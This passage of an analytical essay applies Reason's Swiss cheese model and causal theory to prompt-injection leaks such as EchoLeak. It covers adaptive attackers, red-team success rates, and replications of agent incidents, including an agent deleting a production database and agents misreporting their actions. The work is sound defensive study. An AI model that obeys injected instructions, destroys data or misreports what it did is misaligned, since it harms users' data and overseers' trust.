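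Analysts can use "active failure" in Westrum's sense if they say so, but Reason's conclusions do not follow from that definition. Reason advised investigators to look behind the active failure for causes in training, workload and management. He was assuming that the person who failed worked inside the system, and an outside force may have no such causes behind it.

The two senses would be easy to confuse, because many people who use the model are already unsure of its terms. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey by Perneger, who showed the Swiss cheese diagram to health professionals who regularly used it and asked what its parts meant. Most knew that a slice was a protective barrier and a hole was a failure, but only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes.

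### The model's act

The event in EchoLeak that most resembles a front-line mistake came when the model followed the instructions in the email. This happened at the sharp end, had an immediate effect, and went against what the developers had trained the model to do.

It is less clear whether this was an error in Reason's sense, because his definition refers to a plan and an intended outcome, and a language model may not have intentions as a pilot does. One solution is to compare the model's output with the task the employee set. The employee wanted an answer to a question about work and did not ask the model to send confidential material to a stranger.

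Reason's distinction between errors and violations can also apply, at least roughly, to the model. Ezell and colleagues could not decide whether the model mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's, which would be like an error, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway, which would be more like a violation.

Many engineers would object that a model's tendencies are part of the design. OpenAI trained the model, Microsoft decided what text it would receive, and its tendency to follow well-disguised instructions existed before Aim wrote the email. On this view, the email only revealed a latent condition, and the model's act was not an active failure because the model behaved as its design led it to.

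The objection is right about the tendency, but the act is separate from it. Human errors also come from standing tendencies. Reason wrote in 1990 that people bring their proneness to error into every workplace, and he described psychological precursors, such as time pressure and ignorance of hazards, as latent states. He still counted the resulting unsafe acts separately, because one precursor can lead to many different acts and nobody can predict which. Likewise, the Qwen model that Yu and colleagues tested carried out the attacker's command in only some cases, so the tendency alone did not determine the outcome.

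Reason also discussed a technician whose faulty wiring of a signal box contributed significantly to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. The technician was hardworking but largely self-taught, with bad habits for which the employer was largely responsible, since nobody had provided adequate training or supervision. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason treated the wiring as a largely blameless error that the system had induced. It was still an unsafe act. If the wiring counts as an active failure despite the technician's bad training, it is hard to see why a model's training should keep its act from counting as one.

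The objection does show where investigators should look next. Reason recommended Neil Johnston's substitution test, in which investigators imagine someone else with comparable qualifications and experience in the same position. If this person would probably have done the same, blaming the individual only obscures the system's defects. The test is almost trivial for Copilot, because another copy of the same model would have had the same tendency. A more resistant model might have ignored the email, but Microsoft decided which model to use. Investigators sometimes explain a human operator's action partly by personal factors such as drunkenness or recklessness, but they can trace a model's action entirely to the people who built it, chose it or connected it to the mailbox.

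A better ground for hesitating is that Reason meant active failures to be a human contribution to accidents. His 1990 list of local triggers includes technical faults as a separate item, which would ordinarily cover misbehaving software. But a fault usually means a component has stopped working as it should, whereas Copilot's model was working much as language models normally do. It followed an instruction in its input, as it does when an employee asks for a summary. "Active failure" is therefore an analogy when applied to the model, though a fairly close one, and "technical fault" is not obviously more accurate.

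### The employee's question

The employee's question was the last human action before data could leave, and according to Aim's technical account, the attack depended on it. The employee was also in direct contact with the system, as Reason's 2000 description of an active failure requires. On timing and position alone, the question is a stronger candidate than the attacker's email.

The employee's question does not count as the active failure, because the employee did nothing wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, quotes an example of Reason's in which a piece of returning space debris strikes down a pedestrian who is crossing the street. The pedestrian fails to reach the other side but has made no error, because the event was outside the pedestrian's control. An attack is deliberate, unlike falling debris, but the employee had no more control over it. The question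 also broke no rule, and any colleague might have asked it, since Copilot is meant to answer such questions.

The employee's question belongs in the account as part of the trigger. Without it, the email would have stayed in the mailbox, and the timing of the question probably explains why the leak happened on one day and not another. But calling the question a failure would imply that the employee should have acted differently, perhaps by asking Copilot less or by checking the mailbox for strange emails first, and neither is reasonable to expect.

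### A trigger without an active failure

If neither the attacker nor the employee made an error, and software cannot make one, then EchoLeak had a local trigger but no active failure. That would be unusual by Reason's account. He wrote in the 2000 article that nearly all adverse events involve both active failures and latent conditions, and he said more about the exceptions elsewhere.

Reason's 1993 diagram, one of several versions that Larouzee and Le Coze compared, has an extra path that runs directly from managers' decisions to the defences without passing through anyone at the sharp end. Reason added it after studying many accident reports, including those on Challenger, which showed that a catastrophe could occur without an active error. In 2008 he wrote that unsafe acts at the sharp end "are not essential – though common" in creating gaps in the defences. This fits EchoLeak well, since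 the gaps in the link filter and the list of approved domains existed regardless of what the employee did.

The possibility of an accident without an active failure is relevant to an objection by Nancy Leveson, quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, that the Swiss cheese model treats an operator's unsafe act as the final event and ignores other kinds of active failure at the time of the accident. Larouzee and Le Coze answer that such critics have concentrated on the 2000 version and neglected Reason's other diagrams. They are right about the diagrams, but most people who use the model know only the Swiss cheese version. An analyst who believes that every accident must end with an unsafe act will look for a person who committed one. In EchoLeak, that would have to be either the outside attacker or an employee who only asked a question.

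The drawback of this view is that it can draw attention away from the model. An investigator would certainly want to know what text the model received, what it produced and whether it had ignored similar instructions before. But if everything inside Copilot is a standing condition and the only event is the arrival of an email, there seems to be nothing to investigate about the moment of the leak. The view is safest when it includes the model's response as a separate event, whatever that event is called.

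### Four hard cases

In the original case, the attacker is an outsider and Copilot retrieves the email fairly soon. Changing one of these details makes the four candidates easier to compare. In each hypothetical case below, an office assistant reads some text, follows it as an instruction and leaks private data outside the company. The table applies the tests for an active failure to the sender.

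| Sender and timing | Did the sender make an error? | Did the sender commit a violation? | Did sending the text have an immediate effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker; the assistant reads the text the same day | No | Only in Reason's widest sense | Almost |
| Correspondent who means no harm | No | No | Almost |
| Outside attacker; the text lies unread for months | No | Only in Reason's widest sense | No |
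| Tester with permission | No | No | Almost, but perhaps without harm |
| Employee who plants the text | No | Yes | Only if the assistant reads it soon |

An auditor writes to a finance manager, "Please send the draft accounts to the address below once the board has approved them." The manager later asks the assistant to summarise the week's email, and the assistant sends the accounts without waiting for the board's approval. The auditor has made no error and broken no rule, so the email is not an active failure. Someone who called the attacker's email the active failure in EchoLeak has to identify a different active failure here or say that there was none, although the assistant did the same thing in both cases.

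The other candidates do not have this problem. The assistant's act was wrong in the same way as before, the manager's request was just as innocent, and the email was again a trigger. Classifying by the sender does preserve one real difference, since the auditor, unlike an attacker, will not write again with better wording if the first email has no effect. This difference affects how likely another leak is, but it does not change the explanation of the one that happened.

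An attacker might plant instructions in a shared document in January that the assistant does not retrieve until June, when someone's question first leads it there. By then the document has lain dormant for months, like a latent failure, and Reason's 1990 definition does not restrict latent failures to designers and managers. The definition refers to an accident sequence that somebody could recognise, and nobody at the company could have recognised this one in January, even if one argues that it began with the planting.

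If the planted document is latent after five months but active after five minutes, its classification depends on when somebody happened to ask a question. It makes more sense to separate the planting, which is neither an operator's mistake nor a design decision, from the retrieval, which is the trigger. Treating the document as a resident pathogen has a practical advantage, because administrators could search for it before anyone retrieves it. But the comparison can also mislead them, because deleting the document leaves the assistant just as likely to follow the next one. The document is therefore not a latent condition in the sense that the link filter's gap was. The assistant's act is the easiest candidate to classify, since it happened and took effect in June.

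A company hires a tester to send the attacker's exact text to one of its mailboxes, and some real data reaches the tester's server. The tester's plan succeeded and the company had approved it, so there was neither an error nor a violation. If the tester deletes the data, there may have been no adverse effect either. On the attacker-input view, there was no active failure because the company gave permission, even though the text passed through the same holes to the same kind of destination.

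An event can be a trigger even if it was authorized. Reason's examples of atypical conditions included the electrical tests at Chernobyl, which were planned and served a safety purpose. In the test, the assistant again does what it did in the attack, and testers run the test to observe this. An investigator could call the assistant's act an active failure in a near miss, since Reason's decision tree covers serious incidents in which people narrowly avoided a bad outcome. A tester can also commit an active failure in the ordinary sense, by making an error with real consequences, such as using a server that turns out to be open to the public and leaks the data.

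**An employee who plants the text.** The attacker-input view works best when the attacker is an employee, for example one who hides instructions in a shared file so that colleagues' assistants will send data to a private account. This person is subject to the employer's rules, knowingly broke them and intended the result. The act falls under sabotage in Reason's decision tree, and he clearly meant that category to include someone like this.

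The tree can also distinguish this employee from one who plants text as a prank, expecting a silly answer from the assistant, and accidentally leaks data. The prankster intended the action but not the consequences, so an investigator would next ask whether the prankster knowingly broke safe operating procedures and whether those procedures were clear and workable. The investigator might conclude that the prank was a reckless violation. These questions make sense for a member of staff but would not arise for the other candidates.

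Even so, the employee's act may have no immediate effect, because the file can go unread. It also explains only part of the leak. Investigators can ask why the employee had a grievance, or why one person could put text where everyone's assistant would read it, and the answers may well be latent conditions of the kind Reason had in mind. They would still have to explain why the assistant followed the text, which doesn't depend on whether a colleague or a stranger wrote it.

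## Chance alignment and deliberate search

In Reason's model, the holes in a system's defences line up by chance. He wrote in 1990 that an isolated action has a "vanishingly small" probability of getting through every layer of a highly protected system. An attacker, however, can make repeated attempts. Aim's researchers studied Copilot for months and changed their attack when one of its defences blocked it. Much of Reason's advice still applies to a deliberate search for holes, but his reasoning about probability needs changing.

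### Reason's five assumptions

Reason drew five general assumptions from his comparison between latent failures and resident pathogens:

1. An accident is more likely in a system with more latent failures, because there is a greater chance that some of them will meet the local triggers that complete an accident sequence.
2. Systems that are more complex, interactive, opaque and tightly coupled (with little slack between their parts) contain more latent failures. A simpler system probably needs fewer of them for an accident, since it has fewer defences.
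3. People higher up in an organisation have more opportunity to create latent failures.
4. It is virtually impossible to foresee every local trigger, but people with enough access and knowledge can assess latent failures in advance.
5. Safety specialists would therefore do better to find and neutralise latent failures than to concentrate on preventing active failures.

Reason's numerical evidence was the nuclear industry's analysis, in which operators initiated about 8% of the root causes. He did not show how he arrived at this figure, but failures to follow procedures also made up about 8% of all root causes (16% of the human performance problems). Deficient procedures and documents were much more common, at 43% of the human performance problems. Only 3% of all root causes were external.

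These figures came from the operation of power plants. The analysts had no main category for deliberate attacks, which they would presumably have counted as external causes. The percentages measure how often each kind of weakness happened to contribute to an event. An attacker can choose which weaknesses to use, so one that rarely contributes to accidents could contribute to every attack. The nuclear data are good evidence for looking beyond the control room after an accident, but they cannot show what share of prompt-injection leaks comes from design decisions. Cases like EchoLeak, in which Microsoft could have changed nearly every documented factor, are better evidence for that.

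### How the assumptions fare against an opponent

The assumption that senior people's decisions create bigger weaknesses still holds. An executive who approves an assistant that searches emails from strangers alongside confidential files creates a bigger opportunity for attackers than a developer who leaves one notation out of a filter.

Complexity also matters at least as much as before, because a complicated product gives an attacker more combinations to try. Reason warned that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who control it. Attackers also find it opaque, but they need to understand only one route through it, while defenders have to consider every route.

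The assumption that risk depends on the number of latent failures needs the most revision. In EchoLeak, data could leave through either SharePoint or Teams. If hazards arrived at random, each route would add to the risk, and closing either would reduce it. But closing the SharePoint route would have made no difference to Aim, which had the easier Teams route. Against an attacker, the number of weaknesses matters less than whether a complete route exists and how hard it is to find. A product with dozens of flaws that no outsider can reach or combine could be safer from attack than one with four flaws that an attacker can combine.

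Attackers make the exact trigger even harder to foresee, because they can write new text in response to each new filter. But they make it easier to foresee that some trigger will occur. The Herald's owners could not have known that an unusually high tide would coincide with open bow doors, whereas a company that connects an assistant to outside email can safely assume that somebody will try to exploit it. Attackers can also assess latent failures in advance, as Aim did, although they usually have less access than the developers.

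Reason's preference for dealing with latent failures therefore still makes sense, since an attacker whose email fails can write another. But an attacker, unlike a tide, can be discouraged. An organisation that notices repeated attempts can block the sender or call the police, so it can act on the trigger as well as the conditions it exploits.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a system has three defences that fail independently, and each misses 10% of hazards. The probability that a random hazard gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. If *p* is this probability and an attacker makes *n* independent attempts, the probability that every attempt fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

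| Number of attempts | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A power plant might take years to face a thousand hazards, but a computer can send a thousand emails in an afternoon. If the emails are identical and the mailboxes have the same defences, they are closer to a single attempt, because most will probably get through or most will fail. The danger is that an email that works on one mailbox will work on nearly all of them. Anthropic makes this point in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on how the company tested the model before release.

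### Attackers who learn from failure

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same probability of success. An adaptive attacker can raise that probability by observing the defences and changing the attack.

A combination lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations. If each dial clicked at the correct digit, a thief could set one dial at a time and would need at most 30 tries. An attacker has the same advantage if each defence examines a different part of the attack and the attacker can tell which defence blocked it. The attacker can then keep the parts that worked and change the rest. If each of three defences takes about ten attempts to beat, this search takes about 30 attempts, while blind guessing takes an average of 1,000. A fourth defence of the same quality would raise the average to 10,000 for blind guessing but only to about 40 for the adaptive attacker.

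Aim's search was probably more like the second kind. When the security policy blocked the first image, the researchers knew the domain was the problem. They could look for another domain without changing the wording that had got past the classifier or the notation that had got past the link filter.

Adaptive attackers can also look for weaknesses that several defences share. Suppose 2% of hazards get past all three defences because of a shared blind spot. Each defence could still miss 10% of hazards overall, so testing the defences separately would reveal nothing unusual. A random hazard would get through about 2% of the time, 20 times the original estimate. An attacker who discovered the blind spot could use it in every attempt, and nearly all of those attempts would succeed.

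Copilot's link redaction and image restrictions had a blind spot like this because they relied on the same filter. The Eclectic Light Company's *Dead divers, security exploits, and Swiss cheese* describes another in Apple's macOS. A program that downloads a file is supposed to attach a quarantine flag to it, and programs that unpack the file are supposed to preserve the flag. Before the Catalina version, macOS checked an app for known malware only if it was flagged, so the later safeguards had nothing to act on if the first program didn't attach the flag. Apple reduced this weakness in Catalina by checking every app, flagged or not.

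### Success rates by number of attempts

Most of the available figures on repeated attempts come from Anthropic, which VentureBeat described in February 2026 as the one AI developer publishing such numbers. In September, Anthropic reported results from a Gray Swan benchmark of 37 scenarios in which attackers try to make an AI agent leak private data, destroy data or do other irreversible harm. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions because they worked against several models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

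Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 4.8%, compared with 2.0% in the earlier Gray Swan results. Most of the difference is probably due to the nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks in Anthropic's September report, so the model had not necessarily become weaker.

The next table compares reported results with the formula's predictions. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for a test in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

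| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The formula overestimates every result, although the difference for Fable 5.1 could be due to rounding. The most likely explanation is that attempts are not independent. An average of 4.7% may combine a few scenarios where attacks often succeed with many where they almost never do, and repeating an attack in the second group achieves little. An attacker who only tries more of the same attacks is therefore less dangerous than the formula predicts.

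Anthropic also tested its models against a better attacker, Shade, an automated system from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer models, with 200 attempts at each scenario. It later built a stronger version by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering. The last two columns show results with probes, a safeguard that checks the material an agent retrieves for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

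| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

A stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same scenarios. By the formula, the older attacker would need about 88 attempts to match the stronger attacker's chance of success with one. This is the best evidence here that a success rate depends on both the model and the attacker, and that a low rate against one attacker is a poor guide to the rate against the next.

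The test favored the attacker, which had trained on the scenarios it would face. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model and does not expect real attacks to succeed at such high rates. The gap between the two attackers still shows how much practice can help an attacker.

The Fable 5.1 results also show one safeguard weakening another. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, it can pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test without probes, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and all the successful attacks came through it. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic had added the classifier to prevent misuse by users, but it also exposed a more vulnerable model to text injected by outsiders. An ordinary request reaches the older model only when its content happens to trigger the classifier, but an attacker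 has a reason to try to reach it.

Results were much better in other settings. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its graphical interface, Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts, each in a different one of the 14 scenarios. In a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the company's strongest safeguards on. But the browser attacks had been developed against Opus 4.7, and the attackers did not revise them to get past the new safeguards. The browser result is therefore better evidence of protection against known attacks than against attacks adapted to the safeguards.

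Developers increasingly recognise this limit. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, which left little room to measure improvement. OpenAI had therefore trained an automated attacker through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing. Models have also changed since the Fable 5.1 tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from later in September, says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it reports.

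### Common weaknesses in accidents

A defender of Reason's model could object that the holes in defences are not independent in accidents either. At Chernobyl, the test plan required the operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system, and they later disabled the reactor's remaining defences while improvising in an unstable situation. Reason also pointed out that a single deficiency in training can lead to excessive workload, time pressure and ignorance of hazards. Even without an attacker, multiplying the failure rates of separate defences would have badly underestimated these risks.

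The objection is correct that 0.001 is too low for any system whose defences share a weakness, whatever the hazard. But in the example with a common blind spot, a random hazard hits it 2% of the time, while an attacker who knows about it can exploit it every time.

When a plant narrowly avoids an accident, its operators may learn something, but there is no adversary to learn from it too. An attacker whose attempt is blocked may learn which part to change, while the defenders learn something only if they examine the attempt.

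### Limits on the attacker

Real attackers have limited time, money and knowledge. Anthropic notes that they typically do not know how the target has set up its system, and that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. An imperfect defence can therefore be worth adding. The Eclectic Light Company argues that even a layer with only 80% or 90% effectiveness can completely block many attacks if it closes off the route they depend on.

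Detection makes an extra layer of defence more valuable. Suppose that each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, and each failed attempt has a probability *d* of alerting somebody who then stops the attacker. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being stopped is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). If *d* is 1%, an attacker facing two independent defences that each miss 10% of attacks has about a 50% chance of succeeding. A third such defence reduces this to about 9%.

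The same calculation is less reassuring for the strongest attacks in Anthropic's tests. The probes reduced the stronger Shade attacker's success rate against Opus 5 to 18.21% per attempt, about a fifth of what it had been. At that rate, an attacker with a 1% risk of detection after each failure would still have about a 96% chance of succeeding before being detected. The estimate is rough because it treats all scenarios as equally difficult.

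Attackers can also make their mistakes out of the victim's sight. An attacker may be able to buy the same assistant that a company uses, practise on a private account and send the company only the attack that works. The victim's logs would then contain one email and no failed attempts. The vendor might still notice the practice if it hosts both accounts, and the finished attack might fail if the victim has configured the product differently.

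## Testing causes by removing one factor at a time

Injected text does harm only in a product that acts on it, however much the attacker practises. The simplest prompt-injection leak therefore has two factors. Suppose an office assistant has a design flaw, such as loading images from any web address, and an attacker plants text that exploits it. Private data leaks only if both the flaw and the text are present.

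| | No design flaw | Design flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No injected text | No leak | No leak |
| Injected text | No leak | Leak |

Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. The leak required both the text and the flaw, so both are causes. The test does not rank them, and it cannot be used to assign each a share of the leak, because removing either one would have prevented all of it.

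Epidemiologists face the same problem with diseases that need several conditions at once. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* describes a model in which no component can produce the disease by itself, but each is a cause because the combination would be incomplete without it. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* traces this model to a definition by the philosopher J. L. Mackie, which allows for other combinations producing the same result. For example, an employee could leak the same data without any injected text by emailing it to the wrong person.

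Because a leak requires both the flaw and the text, comparing their average effects doesn't show which matters more. Each factor's average effect depends on how common the other is. Suppose that 90% of assistants have the flaw, 10% receive the text, and the two are independent. Sending the text to every assistant instead of none would raise the share that leak from 0% to 90%. Putting the flaw in every assistant instead of none would raise it from 0% to only 10%. The text's effect is nine times as large only because the flaw is nine times as common. If 90% received the text and 10% had the flaw, the figures would be reversed.

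The result of the but-for test also depends on what the investigator holds fixed. *Sufficient component cause simulations* quotes a definition of a cause as something necessary for the disease at the moment it occurred, with other conditions fixed. By this definition, the Teams service was a cause of the leak in Aim's EchoLeak test, but removing it might not have prevented the leak because Aim could have used SharePoint instead.

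### Choosing one cause among several

John Stuart Mill thought the real cause of an event was the whole set of conditions, and that nobody had the right to call any one of them alone the cause. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) quotes this view and surveys the evidence that people single out causes anyway. Anyone who calls the attacker's input "the cause" needs a criterion beyond the but-for test.

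Deliberate wrongdoing is the criterion that most clearly favours naming the attacker as the cause. In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to describe how people choose causes in everyday life. They thought of a cause as something that interferes with the normal course of events, and a free, deliberate act is the standard example. Dray (1986), in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, explains that people also tend to stop tracing causes backwards when they reach such an act. If someone weakens the bracing of a neighbour's roof before a hurricane and the roof collapses, people will look past the weak bracing to the person who tampered with it, but they will be reluctant to look further back.

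Experiments support this description. Summers reports a study by McClure and colleagues based on Hart and Honoré's example of a small fire spreading through bracken. Participants gave more causal importance to a person who fanned the flames than to a wind that did the same. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, which leaves none for an important message. Both usually take pens, but only the assistant has permission. Although the two did the same thing, participants gave an average rating of 2.2, on a scale from −3 to 3, to the statement that the professor caused the problem, and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant. Psychologists disagree about whether blame itself produces this difference or whether breaking a rule just makes it easier to imagine the person acting otherwise.

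Attention to one factor can also reduce the credit people give to another. McHugh (2024), in *Causal selection and causal decision theory*, describes an experiment in which a player needs both a coin flip and a dice roll to win. Participants were less inclined to say the player won because of the coin when the dice roll was abnormal, although the coin was just as necessary. If people judge attacks this way, a striking attack could make a design flaw seem less important than it was.

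Hart and Honoré made an exception for opportunities that people commonly exploit. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, gives the example of leaving a car unlocked overnight in New York City. The thief acts deliberately, but leaving the car unlocked is still a cause of the loss. Connecting an assistant to outside email is similar, because attacks on the assistant are predictable too. So even on Hart and Honoré's account, the design can still be a cause when the attacker acts deliberately.

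Lipton thought the exception should be wider. In one of Hart and Honoré's cases, someone negligently leaves a lift shaft open, and a boy posing as the lift operator invites a victim to step into it. Lipton argues that the open shaft is a cause if it made the injury significantly more likely, even if such tricks are rare, but not if the boy was so determined that he would almost certainly have found another way to do harm. In EchoLeak, this test gives different results for narrow and broad flaws. The Teams service may have added little to the likelihood of a leak, because the data could also have leaked through SharePoint. Combining strangers' emails with private files added a great deal, because without it the email's instructions could not have reached the data.

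Hart and Honoré's other main criterion was departure from the normal. A house fire needs oxygen, but people name the short circuit as the cause. In Dray's example, people blame a hurricane for the damage where hurricanes are unheard of, but blame residents for not preparing where hurricanes are common. Prompt injection has become more familiar since the Bing Chat report of 2023, so the criterion now points more towards a failure to prepare for it. But the criterion also rules out weaknesses that every product shares. No language model enforces a boundary between instructions and data, so the lack of one is normal and would never count as the cause. An analyst can avoid this by comparing the product with how it ought to work, but Dray points out that choosing such a standard involves a value judgement.

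Lipton prefers to ask what the questioner is comparing the event with. A drought can explain why a famine happened this year and not last year, while a lack of food reserves explains why it happened in one country and not in another that had them. Similarly, the attacker's email may explain why an assistant leaked data on Tuesday and not on Monday. To explain why this assistant leaked data when another that received the same email did not, an investigator needs a difference between the two products, such as whether each one loads images.

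Someone who wants to prevent the next leak may prefer to name a factor they can do something about. For Microsoft this would be the design, and for the police it might be the attacker. Choosing a factor this way is useful for dividing up the work, but the leak has the same causes whoever investigates it.

How many future cases a change would cover depends less on who is asking. Deleting one email prevents only the leak that email would cause, whereas keeping outside text away from private data prevents leaks of this kind however the text is worded. *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (Franklin-Hall, 2015) proposes a related criterion for explanations in general that trades off abstraction against stability. Roughly, a good choice of cause leaves out unnecessary detail and still holds when other conditions vary. This favours a design flaw over one particular email,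 but not necessarily over "somebody sent hostile text", which is just as abstract and applies to many products.

People who use different criteria can disagree about "the cause" while agreeing on all the facts. Woodward argues in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that selecting a cause is only one kind of causal judgement, and that the influence of social norms on this selection does not threaten the objectivity of causal claims in general. Whether a leak would have happened without the text, or without the flaw, is still a factual question that researchers can sometimes answer by experiment.

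### Rebuilding reported incidents

After a plane crash, investigators can usually only imagine what would have happened if something had been different. Training slides by Laursen, hosted by the International Civil Aviation Organization, list such counterfactual reasoning among the traps of traditional investigations. With AI agents (assistants that can act through software tools), researchers can rebuild the situation, change one thing and run it again.

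Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built a system called ROGUE-AI to do this. It takes a public report of an incident, identifies the hazard that the report blames, and rebuilds the situation offline with synthetic data. It also builds a matched control, which is the same except that the hazard is missing. The effect of the hazard on a model *M* is the difference between two probabilities:

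τ_*M* = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

Here *h* is the harm, *H* is the presence of the hazard and ¬*H* is its absence. The "do" means the experimenters set the hazard themselves instead of observing where it occurs. If a model caused harm in 40% of runs with the hazard and 1% without it, the estimated effect would be 39 percentage points. Wang and colleagues count a report as correct for a model if the true effect is greater than zero.

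The main example is the July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. The report attributed the deletion to the agent's development work sharing a database with the live site. In the rebuilt version, running the software's tests wipes 1,206 production records, while in the control the tests use a temporary database. The tested models wiped the records in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs.

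The comparison is fair only if the hazard can cause the harm, the harm cannot occur without the hazard, and nothing else differs. Software checks these conditions before the main runs, partly by running a scripted agent that behaves recklessly. To stay close to the report, the builders may not add any rule, pressure or hint that is not in it, and an agent attempting the task in an ordinary way must encounter the hazard. After each run, ordinary code checks files, sent messages and network logs to determine whether harm occurred, because agents often misreport what they have done.

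Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and built 108 replications of 96 incidents. They ran five models from four companies three times in each condition. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of the incident runs and in at most 1% of the control runs. The researchers then diagnosed the replications that had produced no harm and reran them with older models or corrected details. They eventually reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the 108 replications.

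### Removing the injected text

For a prompt injection, the matched control replaces the injected text with neutral text of the same length in the same place and leaves the product unchanged. In the two-by-two table, this moves the system from the cell with the leak to the one above it. The experimenters removed the text because the reports named it as the cause. If the reports had named image loading, the experimenters would have needed a different control. A positive result therefore confirms that the text was a cause, but not that it was the only or most important one.

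The next table gives the percentage of runs that ended in harm. "Outside instructions" covers the 43 replications in which an agent might follow instructions from a source such as a web page or email.

| Model | Outside instructions | Their controls | No attacker (48 replications) | Their controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 0% | 24% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
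| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 1% | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 1% | 29% | 0% |

Removing the instructions made a large difference for DeepSeek's model but none for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused no harm in 138 runs that contained them. By Wang and colleagues' definition, the instructions caused harm with DeepSeek's model but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Whether an input causes a leak therefore depends partly on the system that receives it.

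Twelve of the replications rebuilt publicly documented exploits of real products, including EchoLeak. Across the five models, they produced harm in 2 of 180 runs. The rate was low partly because the attacker's text did not always reach the model. It did so in 108 of the 166 runs with logs. Even if both harmful runs were among those 108, the rate for them would be below 2%.

GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, did much worse. In five replications of public exploits, including attacks on ServiceNow's business software and Perplexity's Comet browser, it caused harm in five to ten of the ten runs for each. It caused none in 100 control runs. For this model, the injected text was clearly a but-for cause of the harm. The model's tendency to follow that text was also a but-for cause, since newer models mostly ignored the public exploits.

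Eleven of these replications needed product details that the reports had left out, and 8 of them reproduced the harm once the builders added those details. The 8 included ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, and a data leak from the notes application Notion. Four of the exploits depended on the product's interface loading an image from the agent's reply. A simulation without this feature accidentally removes part of the design flaw, so even a model that obeys the injected text will not leak anything. The results show how a missing product feature can make injected text look harmless, but they are not a controlled test of image loading, because the added details varied and the later rounds also used older models.

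EchoLeak did not reproduce even in the later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the injected requests as an attack and refused them. Wang and colleagues say that a failed replication does not show that a report is false, and Aim had demonstrated this attack on the real product, so the result is better evidence of how later models respond to a well-known attack. The researchers also did not write new text to defeat each model, as an adaptive attacker would.

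Reports rarely include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model's version or the earlier conversation, so the simulations use neutral defaults. Any of these details could affect whether a model follows injected text. Only ten replications also ran in real agent products, and all ten concerned destructive actions, so the injection results depend entirely on simulations. Even when none of 15 runs produces harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 20%.

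The results can also depend on how an incident is reconstructed. When a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from the same records, harm occurred at a similar overall rate, in 11 of 30 runs compared with 11 of 33. But for 5 of the 11 incidents, the two versions differed on whether the incident would happen again. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any one incident, including EchoLeak.

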